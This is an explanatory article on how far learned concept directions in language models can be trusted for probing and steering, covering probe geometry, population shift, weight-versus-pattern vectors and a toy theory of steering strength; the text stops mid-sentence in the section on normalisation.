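# How far a learned concept direction can be trusted: large activation shifts and changed populations

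## What a concept direction is, and what it means to use one beyond its data

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal state that points from examples without a concept towards examples with it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, have fitted directions for the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review and a chat model's refusal of a request, among other concepts. They use these directions to detect the concept as the network processes new input, or to change the network's behaviour by moving its internal state along the direction. Both uses tend to go beyond the examples used to fit the direction. For example, researchers might apply a detector trained on short factual sentences to long documents, or multiply a vector computed from ordinary text until its effect becomes visible. Working out how far each use can go before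 the direction stops representing the same concept takes both mathematics and measurement.

### Activations, and a direction for truth

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the next layer works from that total. We can think of an activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model common in this literature.

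Truth is a convenient example because labels are easy to get. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran the LLaMA-2 models on datasets of short statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the residual stream at the full stop that ends each statement. They chose that position because swapping activations there between a true and a false version of a statement changed whether the model labelled it TRUE or FALSE. They then computed the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻. The difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ is called the difference-of-means vector, and it is one of the simplest concept directions.

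To read the concept in a new activation h, one computes a score:

w · h + b

Here w is the direction, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A score above zero counts as "true". A classifier of this form is called a linear probe. Its w can be the difference-of-means vector, or logistic regression can fit both w and b to the labels. Using a direction to classify in this way is called readout.

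To steer, one replaces the activation by

h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from the altered vector. Here v is the direction and α the steering strength. Marks and Tegmark scaled v so that adding it once would take the average false statement to the probe score of the average true one. They then added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and asked the model for a label. On their scale, 0 means that nothing changed and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. The difference-of-means vector from the city statements reached 0.77 in the model with 13 billion parameters. A vector fitted on geography had moved verdicts about Spanish.

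### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) identifies at least three meanings of this claim in use. In the subspace sense, differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are parallel. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept's value. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. The three senses have no obvious connection, and in a talk on this work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the speaker recalls quickly giving up on whether the hypothesis was true in order to work out what it meant.

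A concept, in their formalisation, is any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" pin it down. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists, as with sex and language: "king", "queen", "roi", "reine". The last step of a language model turns its final activation h into probabilities by comparing it with a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, the probability being proportional to exp(h · γ(y)). Suppose that the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on all point along one direction, γ_W. Then, for a given pair of words,

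log-odds of "queen" over "king" = k (h · γ_W)

where k is a positive number that depends on the pair. That is a linear probe, so measurement follows from the subspace property.

Intervention needs another vector, v_W. Park and colleagues define it through pairs of contexts, such as the opening of one sentence with "He" and with "She", that shift the odds for the target concept but not for any concept separable from it. They prove that v_W · γ_W is positive and that v_W · γ_Z is zero for every separable concept Z. Replacing h with h + αv_W in the formula above therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by αk(v_W · γ_W), which is exactly proportional to α, and leaves the log-odds for Z unchanged. They tested this in LLaMA-2 7B on the fragment "Long live the". As α increased from 0 to 0.4, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

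This result has two limits. First, the vector used to measure a concept and the vector used to intervene on it belong to different spaces. They coincide only under a special inner product, which Park and colleagues estimate from the spread of the word vectors. In ordinary coordinates, converting one into the other requires multiplying by a matrix. Second, the theory covers only the final activation. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future work.

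### Why reading a concept does not establish control over it

The response to a direction is the change in the model's output when its activation moves along that direction. Good readout and strong response often go together, but good readout is not reliable evidence of strong response, and Marks and Tegmark give a geometric reason. Suppose that truth lies along one direction and that an unrelated feature, which also varies across the statements, lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. A probe separates the classes better if it tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the other feature. But pushing the activation along the tilted direction moves it partly along something other than truth. In their 13-billion-parameter model, when vectors from the city statements were used to push the activation, the logistic regression vector scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means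 vector scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller (0.55 against 0.58).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed a family of directions ranging from a probe with a strong correction for the spread within each class to the plain difference-of-means vector. They tested each direction for both probing and steering in three models. To make the comparison fair, they held the side effect equal across directions, measured as the average change in next-word predictions on neutral sentences. Probing worked best near the corrected end, where the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, though, the best probe moved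 the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Sentiment was a partial exception. Its best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered better still, but that advantage shrank or vanished when probing and steering used matched texts.

A second gap, separate from tilt, is that an activation can contain information that no later layer uses, or that appears too late to affect the output. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares layers in multimodal models. Probes work best where the representation of a concept has become fully separable, while steering works best earlier, before the model has committed to a particular word. The usual way to test whether a model relies on a feature, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, is to remove the decodable direction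 and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

Conversely, a vector that makes a model answer TRUE need not be a vector for truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted one vector on nonfactual text whose last word was either probable or improbable. It performed poorly as a probe for truth, and worse than chance on some datasets. When used to push the model's activations, however, it scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the vectors fitted on truth itself. They could not fully explain this result.

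### Local and global linearity

"Linear" can describe the readout or the response, and in each case the property can hold in one region of activation space or everywhere.

A readout is locally linear if some w and b separate the concept within one population, meaning one distribution of inputs and the activations they produce. It is global if the same w separates the classes in every population. In a common intermediate case, w still ranks true above false in a new population, but the threshold b has moved. AUROC does not detect this shift because it depends only on ranking, but accuracy at a fixed threshold does. A global direction can exist even when a particular fitted vector is not global. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of truth, well below guessing, yet training on all the domains together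 produced a direction that did well on every one.

For the response, let f(h) be some measure of the output, say the log-odds of TRUE over FALSE. The effect of a push is S(α) = f(h + αv) − f(h), and the response is linear if doubling α doubles S. Any smooth function passes this test for small enough pushes, because near h

S(α) ≈ α (v · ∇f(h))

where ∇f(h), the gradient, collects the sensitivity of f to each entry of h. Local linearity of the response is therefore cheap, and a small experiment that finds it has learned little about large pushes. Global linearity would require the slope v · ∇f(h) to be the same at every α and for every input. A network can fail on either count. The curve may bend as α grows, or it may be straight for each input and steep for some inputs, flat for others. The choice of f matters as well: a probability cannot rise above 1, so an effect that is linear in log-odds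 must flatten when someone plots it as a probability.

### Four claims about a stronger push

When someone reports that a direction "works" at high strength, the report can mean any of four things.

| Claim | What has to hold as α rises |
|---|---|
| The effect is proportional to the push | S(2α) = 2S(α) |
| The effect keeps growing | S(α) rises with every increase in α |
| The output stays coherent | The text remains fluent and unrelated abilities remain intact |
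| The direction still denotes the same concept | The change is still a change in that concept, and separable concepts stay where they were |

If the effect of a shift along a concept direction is proportional to the shift's size, α, then it grows with α, but an effect can keep growing long after it stops being proportional. It cannot grow forever in a transformer, because the layers rescale the activation to a standard length before computing on it. Neither proportionality nor growth ensures that the output stays coherent. The theorem of Park and colleagues guarantees that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" change linearly with α, however large α is, but this would be true even if both words had become far less probable than some third word.

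Measured limits do differ. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers prose between calm and storm, using pushes of 5 to 50% of the activation's usual length. Control was best at moderate to high strength in the middle layers, where coherence was already declining. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), Raj steered four models for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He picked the settings with the largest behavioural gain that seemed to lower scores by at most one percentage point on each of three standard benchmarks, then tested the same settings on fresh questions. Of the 24 settings with a nonzero push, 23 still moved the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss. His cautious confidence bounds may explain some of that drop, but the behavioural effect clearly held up better on new questions than the evidence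 that steering was harmless.

The point at which steered text becomes incoherent also depends on more than the size of the push. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many candidate features. Pushing hard against one feature produced filler sentences about strategy, while pushing against several at once produced placeholder text, even though the two pushes changed the activation's length and angle by almost the same amounts.

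Meaning is the hardest of the four to check because researchers usually assume it when they measure success. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person forms by adding a probe's vector to the activation. The concept reached its target probability, but along the way a good deal of probability went to unrelated words such as "to". They attribute this to what they call a type mismatch, since a probe is a rule for scoring activations but adding it to an activation treats it as a displacement. Their alternative makes the change in a transformed space and disturbs the other words less. A direction can also lose its meaning at ordinary steering strengths. In Raj's free-text tests, pushing along the hallucination vector and pushing against it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale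 of 0 to 4.

### Displacement and population shift

A concept direction can be used beyond its data in two ways. An intervention can move an activation far from where the input placed it, and the distance it moves is called displacement. Someone can also apply the direction to inputs that differ from those used to learn it, and this difference is called population shift.

Adding αv moves an activation by the length of αv, which depends on v as well as on the strength α. Whether that displacement is large depends on the scale of the activations, which varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Raj therefore divides the length of αv by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. Marks and Tegmark use the gap between the class means as their unit, which relates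 the displacement to a difference between real inputs. Displacement can also be compared with the change that occurs naturally when a model goes from one task to another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Steering at natural scale did very little, so the vectors that worked did not simply recreate the activation that the model has when it performs the target task.

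Negating the test statements can be enough of a population shift to reverse a probe's output, even when nothing alters the activations directly. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the affirmative statements. On the negated ones, in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC was about 0, which means they separated true statements from false ones almost completely but with the sign reversed. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that such reversals occur because a feature like "these two names go together" agrees with truth in affirmative statements but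 contradicts it in negated ones, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish that feature from truth. A population can also drift during one long conversation.

Steering combines the two routes, because it produces activations that belong to no population of inputs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a strong version of this. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation almost surely (with probability 1) matches none of them. The proof applies equally to tiny and huge pushes, and it doesn't show how far the steered activation lies from the nearest real one. That distance matters for trust because labelled examples offer some guide to what a state means near real activations, but there are no labels far from them. The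 probe's score can't replace those labels. For a steered activation the score is w · h + b + α(w · v), which rises with α whenever w and v point broadly the same way, whether or not the model's later layers still process the result as they would a true statement.

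## Why a separating direction depends on the sample it was fitted to

The best weights for a linear probe depend on how the concept shifts the activations and on how the activations vary for other reasons. If this other variation differs between two samples, probes fitted to them can give different directions for the same concept, even when the network represents it in exactly the same way. The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the activations in each class have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

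### The best separator for two Gaussian classes

Suppose that activations with the concept have mean μ⁺, that those without it have mean μ⁻, and that both classes scatter around their means in the same way. The covariance matrix Σ describes this scatter. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual dimensions, and its other entries record how each pair of dimensions varies together. The probability density of the positive class at an activation h is then proportional to

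exp(−½ (h − μ⁺)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ⁺))

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, and ᵀ marks a vector written as a row, so that the product is a single number. The density of the negative class has the same form, with μ⁻ in place of μ⁺. The log-odds that h belongs to the positive class are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, plus the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes. When one multiplies out the brackets, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in both densities and cancels. What is left is linear in h:

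log-odds = w · h + b

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

b = −½ w · (μ⁺ + μ⁻) + log(n⁺/n⁻)

Here n⁺/n⁻ is the ratio of positive to negative examples in the population. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis. Under these assumptions, as Sadeghi and Becker point out, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression has the same ideal direction.

The direction w therefore depends on both μ⁺ − μ⁻, which describes what changes with the concept, and Σ, which describes what varies while the concept stays fixed, such as topic, sentence length and style. Σ can differ in a new population even if the concept stays the same. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark multiply by Σ⁻¹ only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and otherwise score activations with the difference of means alone.

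With small samples, the direction also depends on the individual examples. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, of negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, has 354 rows, while an activation has several thousand dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, some linear rule will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many directions then fit the training data equally well. As the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, logistic regression tends towards the direction with the widest margin (the largest gap between the classes), and this need not be Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Testing on held-out examples shows whether such a probe has merely fitted chance patterns in its sample. The rest of this section covers a problem that remains even with unlimited data.

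### The same concept with different noise

Suppose an activation has only two dimensions, x₁ and x₂, and the positive and negative classes are equally common. The positive class has mean (1, 0) and the negative class has mean (−1, 0), so the concept affects only x₁. Within each class, both dimensions have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

The formula gives w proportional to (1, −0.8). The probe puts a large weight on x₂, even though x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, because x₂ is correlated with the noise in x₁. When x₂ is high, x₁ is probably high too, whatever the class, so subtracting 0.8x₂ removes much of that noise. This raises accuracy from 84% with x₁ alone to about 95%.

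If a new population has the same class means and variances but x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, there is no shared noise to subtract, and the term −0.8x₂ only adds noise. The old probe then scores about 78%, while the best possible accuracy is 84%. If the correlation is −0.8, x₁ tends to be low when x₂ is high, so the correction has the wrong sign and the old probe scores about 72%. But a probe refitted on this population has weights proportional to (1, 0.8) and reaches 95% again.

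| Noise correlation in the population tested | Probe fitted at 0.8 | Difference of means | Probe refitted on that population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| 0 | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| −0.8 | 72% | 84% | 95% |

The concept is just as separable at −0.8 as at 0.8, but the direction that separates it best has turned by 77 degrees. Moving the old probe's threshold would not help, because by symmetry the best threshold is zero in every row. The probe's AUROC also falls from 0.99 to 0.80, so it ranks examples less accurately. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models, where probes for answer correctness fail on distant data although linear probes fitted afresh on each distribution can still do well.

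The difference-of-means vector is (2, 0) in all four populations. It doesn't depend on Σ, so it doesn't rotate, but it separates the classes less well wherever there is correlated noise to remove. In this example, the fitted probe performs better only while the noise correlation stays above 0.4. The probe is the better choice for someone who expects the background to stay the same, and the difference of means for someone who expects it to change a good deal.

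### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) explains why such a map can mislead, which could lead a surgeon who relied on it to cut in the wrong place. In one of its examples, the two classes differ only in the first of two measurement channels, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though the second channel's correlation with the class label is just 0.04.

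They distinguish two kinds of vector. A filter is what one multiplies the data by to recover a signal, and the weights of a probe are a filter. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to pick up the signal and also suppress the noise, so its entries mix the two. Haufe and colleagues prove that each linear filter has exactly one matching pattern. For a single signal, the pattern is

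a = Σₓw / variance of (w · x)

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes pooled. In the two-dimensional example above, Σₓ has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), because the gap between the class means adds 1 to the variance of x₁. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0). The weight on x₂ has disappeared, and the pattern lies exactly along the difference of means.

They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a different random noise covariance each time. The true signal pattern was known, so they could measure how closely each estimate matched it. Plain logistic regression weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, still well short of the 0.96 to 0.99 that the converted patterns reached. The weights also varied much more from one dataset to the next.

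The conversion also works in reverse. Given a known pattern and the covariance of new data, one can solve for the filter that best extracts the signal from those data. In the example, the old pattern (1, 0) and the covariance of the population at −0.8 give weights proportional to (1, 0.8), the same as refitting. This requires activations from the new population but no labels. It assumes that the pattern has not changed, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

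*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) brought the distinction to concept activation vectors, the name that researchers on image networks use for concept directions. The paper shows that for a yes-or-no concept the pattern is the difference of means. It also proves that correlated noise tilts the weights of logistic regression and of support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier. Differences in scale can also tilt the weights. Multiplying one dimension of the activations by 1,000 multiplies that entry of the pattern by 1,000, but it divides the matching logistic regression weight by 1,000. Standardising each dimension first prevents this, but according to the paper, researchers commonly skip that step.

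To test the vectors on real networks with a known true direction, the team inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how each image's activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the pattern was closer to this change than the support vector machine's weights were, but the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The pattern also worked better for training the network to stop using the timestamp. Before correction, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the relevance in the network's decisions, by a standard attribution method. Training against the pattern reduced this to 26%, while training against classifier weights reduced it only to between 54 and 60%. In a ResNet18 network, neither kind of vector made much difference.

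In language models, the two vectors can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between the probe weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of more than 70 degrees. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99.

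Marks and Tegmark used this tilt between the two directions to explain why a probe that classifies well can steer badly. In the two-dimensional example, steering along the weights (1, −0.8) far enough to raise x₁ by 1 also lowers x₂ by 0.8, although the concept has nothing to do with x₂. Steering along the difference of means does not change x₂. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend patterns for tasks that need an accurate direction and classifier weights for tasks that only need to detect the concept.

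### Where a linear score reverses the evidence

The derivation assumed that both classes have the same covariance. If they don't, the h² term no longer cancels, and the true log-odds are curved. A straight line may still approximate the curve well near the data, but it can give the log-odds the wrong sign far from it.

A single dimension is enough to show this. Let x be the projection of an activation onto some direction. Suppose that x follows N(0, 1) without the concept, meaning a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and N(2, 0.5²) with it, and that the two classes are equally common. The true log-odds that the concept is present are

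−1.5x² + 8x − 7.31

This expression is positive only between about 1.17 and 4.16. Above 4.16 the concept is probably absent, even though 4.16 is closer to the positive mean of 2 than to the negative mean of 0, because the positive class is much narrower. A value of 5 lies six standard deviations from the positive mean and five from the negative mean, so it is less extreme for the negative class.

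A linear probe can't represent a second change of sign. With the average of the two variances, the formula for w and b gives the score 3.2(x − 1).

| x | True log-odds | Linear probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 9.6 |
| 5 | −4.8 | 12.8 |
| 6 | −13.3 | 16.0 |

At x = 5 the true odds are about 120 to 1 against the concept, but the probe's score corresponds to odds of more than 300,000 to 1 in favour of it. Ordinary testing would miss the problem. The linear probe is right on 90.9% of examples, and the best possible rule, which uses both boundaries, is right on 91.5%. Almost all of that difference comes from the lower boundary, which the probe places at 1 instead of 1.17. Only about one example in 86,000 lies above the upper boundary of 4.16, so a test set of 10,000 would most likely contain none.

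The failure occurs on the side where the narrower class lies. If the positive class were the wider one, the probe would classify extremely high values correctly and extremely low ones incorrectly. In many dimensions, this failure can occur along any direction where the classes' spreads differ, because the quadratic term of the log-odds grows with the square of the distance, while the linear term grows only in proportion to the distance.

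The crossing point at 4.16 may not hold for a real network, because it depends on the Gaussian formula being accurate in the far tails, where there are hardly any examples to check it against. Other tail shapes would put the reversal somewhere else or remove it. In a real network too, however, a high probe score far outside the typical range, the interval of projections that ordinary inputs produce, is an extrapolation.

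### Which kinds of population shift move the direction

Statisticians classify population shifts by which part of the relation between activations and labels stays fixed. Let y be the label.

In label shift, the share of positive examples changes, but the activations within each class keep the same distribution. Only the term log(n⁺/n⁻) in the formula changes, so b changes but w does not. Suppose someone fits the probe from the two-dimensional example on equal classes and uses it where one input in a hundred is positive. Its AUROC is still 0.99, but at the old threshold only about one in six of the inputs it flags is positive. Lowering b by 4.6, the logarithm of 99, restores the correct log-odds.

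In covariate shift, the distribution of activations changes, but the probability of the label given the activation, P(y | h), stays the same. If the log-odds are linear everywhere, neither w nor b needs to change. If they are curved, the best linear fit depends on where the activations lie. In the one-dimensional example, the log-odds rise until x = 2.67 and then fall, so a probe refitted on inputs with x between 3 and 5 would have a negative weight, even though P(y | h) is unchanged.

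The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which weights each training example during fitting by how much more common activations like it are in the new population than in the old one. This requires overlap, meaning that anything that can occur in the new population must also have had some chance of occurring in the old one. Weighting can't make up for examples missing from the training set, so it helps little with activations that steering has pushed outside the data.

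The remaining possibility is that P(y | h) changes, as it did when the noise correlation went from 0.8 to −0.8. An activation at (0.5, 1) has a 16% chance of being positive in the original population and a 99.9% chance in the other, even though the class means are the same and the network may represent the concept just as before. This kind of shift can rotate the best direction however much data one has, and reweighting old examples cannot correct for it because their labels reflect the old relation between h and y.

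Moving to a new set of texts can change how activations relate to labels, so it is not always just a covariate shift. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) gives two reasons this can happen when a method sees only the model's representation. The label may depend on something outside the text, such as who wrote it, or the representation may have lost relevant information that the text contains. For example, if a layer does not record whether a claim refers to this year or last year, a true claim and a false one can produce the same activation. The chance that this activation goes with a true claim then depends on how many claims of each kind the population contains, so P(y | h) can change even though every text keeps its label.

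Lin and colleagues bound the error that such omitted variables cause in estimates of performance on the new population. The bound is a product of five factors. Researchers can estimate two from the available data: how well the representation predicts the model's errors, and how much the two populations overlap. The other three are how much the omitted variables would add to predicting the errors, how much they would add to telling the populations apart, and how strongly these two contributions are correlated. Without labels from the new population, researchers can only choose plausible values for these three and calculate the worst case. So a favourable estimate from unlabelled data depends partly on an assumption about what the activations leave out.

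### Spurious correlates and the limits of held-out accuracy

A spurious correlate is a feature that correlates with the concept in the fitting sample but is not part of it, and the correlation may reverse elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark measured one such correlate of truth, the probability a model assigns to a statement's text. For their statements about cities, the log probability assigned by LLaMA-2-70B had a correlation of 0.85 with truth. When they negated the statements, the correlation was −0.63. For Spanish vocabulary, it went from 0.95 to −0.89. Text probability therefore reverses under negation, like the association between names that they suspected was causing probes to reverse on negated statements.

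Using the difference of means does not remove the effect of a spurious correlate. Noise unrelated to the label averages out, but a spurious correlate is related to the label, so it shifts the class means. Suppose that x₁ carries truth, with class means of ±1, and x₂ carries text probability, with class means of ±2, and that both have independent noise with variance 1. The best probe and the difference of means then both point along (1, 2), with an accuracy of 98.7%. If the class means of x₂ switch signs in a new population, accuracy falls to about 9%, far worse than guessing. A probe that used x₁ alone would score 84% in both populations.

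Held-out accuracy on the original population would favour the wrong probe, because the held-out examples contain the same correlate with the same sign. On those examples, the probe that uses the correlate scores 15 points higher than the one that reads only truth. Collecting more examples from that population would make the 98.7% estimate more precise but no more relevant to the new population. If the concept and the correlate always occur together, a probe for either one gives the same answer on every available example, and no statistic computed from those labels can distinguish the two probes.

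Converting weights to patterns doesn't solve this either. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated processes, and that data analysis alone cannot show whether two processes occur together naturally or only because of the experiment's design. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts from pattern vectors and tries to separate the directions for correlated concepts after fitting them.

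A more direct remedy is to include examples in which the concept appears without the correlate, or the correlate without the concept. Marks and Tegmark did this by training on affirmative and negated city statements together. In the numerical example, mixing equal amounts of the two populations makes the average of x₂ the same for true and false statements. The difference of means and the best linear probe then both point along x₁ and score 84% everywhere. But this removes only correlates whose relationship with truth reverses in the added data. A feature that correlates with truth in both sets, such as a habit of the people who wrote the statements, would still be part of the direction.

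## What theory predicts when an activation is pushed far along a direction

Labelled examples are a poor guide to activations far from real ones, so predicting the effect of a large push requires an account of how the network turns activations into words. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026) derived one for a very simple language model and compared its predictions with the behaviour of eleven real models.

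### A language model simple enough to solve

In the simple model, a concept is a set of tokens, and each token belongs to exactly one concept. One example has nine letters in three groups: lowercase, uppercase and Greek. Every context (the text so far) contains letters from a single group. The next letter can come from any group, but each letter has one fixed probability after contexts from its own group and a lower fixed probability after all other contexts.

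The model stores a separate activation h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score per token, called a logit. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, as in a real language model. The model has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation. A second assumption is that training is perfect, so the predicted probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data.

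Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about concepts is unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. They consider the assumption of perfect training reasonable because large models memorise much of their data. Gradient descent also achieved almost perfect training on a toy dataset of this kind, reaching a loss of 1.3318 when the lowest possible value was about 1.3317.

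The steering vector v is the difference of means between some contexts from the target concept and equally many from outside it. Because the logits are linear in h, adding αv to an activation adds α times the difference in average logits between the two sets. In a perfectly trained model the logits are log probabilities plus a constant that cancels. It follows that

steered probability of z ∝ p(z | c) × exp(αM(z))

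M(z) = average log p(z) over the positive contexts − average log p(z) over the negative contexts

Here p(z | c) is the unsteered probability of token z after context c, and ∝ means "proportional to". Every result about the simple model follows from this formula. M(z) is positive for each token in the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

### How token probabilities rise, peak and fall

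Suppose the letters a, b and c have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 10% after a lowercase context, and 2%, 3% and 5% after any other. A, B and C have the same respective probabilities after an uppercase context and after any other. The Greek letters have a combined probability of 80% after a Greek context and 10% after any other. We build v from lowercase contexts minus uppercase ones, then steer the model after an uppercase context. Each unit of α multiplies the weights of a, b and c by 20, 10 and 2, divides those of A, B and C by the same factors, and leaves the Greek letters' weights unchanged. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

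| α | a | b | c | All lowercase | All Greek | All uppercase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 16% | 12% | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 71% | 26% | 2% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |

At α = 1 the model predicts exactly what it would predict after a lowercase context, because v is the gap between the two groups. At α = 2 it gives the letter "a" a probability of 71%, although no context in the training data gives that letter more than 40%. Pushing beyond α = 1 therefore concentrates the output on whichever letter best distinguishes lowercase contexts from uppercase ones, rather than making it more like ordinary lowercase text. This is easy to miss when measuring only the total probability of lowercase letters, because its rise from 80% to 99% looks like better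 steering.

The general theorem comes from the slope of each curve:

rate of change of p(z) = p(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average is taken over the steered distribution, so it rises with α as steering moves probability towards tokens with high M. A token therefore gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability once the average exceeds its M. Tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability as α increases, and tokens with the lowest M keep losing it. All other tokens have a single peak, which may lie at a negative α. Tokens outside the target concept have lower M than those inside it, so they peak at a smaller α. In the example, the Greek letters peak at α = 0.5, c near 0.7 and b near 1.3. The position of each peak also depends on the context, so the same α can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

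Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the total probability of a whole concept is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, of a quantity ν(α) plus a constant. For the target concept, ν always increases with α and its slope has a fixed upper limit. These properties make the result useful, because any number between 0 and 1 is the sigmoid of something. In the example, ν is close to a straight line, with the log-odds of a lowercase letter rising by 3.6, 3.1 and 3.0 over the first three units of α.

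The theorem also covers concepts that contain neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens, such as the Greek letters here. The *change* in such a concept's probability tends to minus the starting probability, so the probability goes to zero. The proof confirms this, although in the paper's prose the probability "converges back to its unsteered value". Garreau's (2026) talk on the same work, *Towards understanding steering strength*, gives the same limit as the theorem and describes the curve as a bump. In the table, the Greek letters start at 10%, rise to 16%, return to 10% at α = 1 and then fall almost to zero.

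This seems to conflict with the theorem of Park and colleagues, in which steering leaves separable concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the papers make different assumptions and define a concept's probability differently. The definitions explain at least part of the conflict. Steering multiplies the probabilities of all the Greek letters by the same factor, so the odds of one against another stay the same even as their total probability falls toward zero. Someone who checked only those odds would conclude that steering had not affected the Greek letters.

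### The cost of a push

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. A perfectly trained model has the lowest cross-entropy possible on its training data, so a small push in either direction can only increase it. The theorem gives the size of the increase near zero:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½α² × average variance of M

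The variance is over the model's unsteered predictions in each context. In the example, where the three kinds of context are equally common, the increase is about 0.91α², or 0.009 for a push of α = 0.1. Doubling the push to 0.2 quadruples the increase.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This conclusion assumes perfect training. If a model is not fully trained on a task, a small push in the right direction can reduce its loss on that task. The quadratic rule also applies only when α is near zero. At large α, the same calculation shows the simple model's loss growing linearly without limit. Real transformers behave differently because of normalisation.

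### What normalisation does to a large push

A transformer rescales activations to a standard length before every layer and once more before it produces logits. In the most common version,

norm(h) = √d × h / |h|

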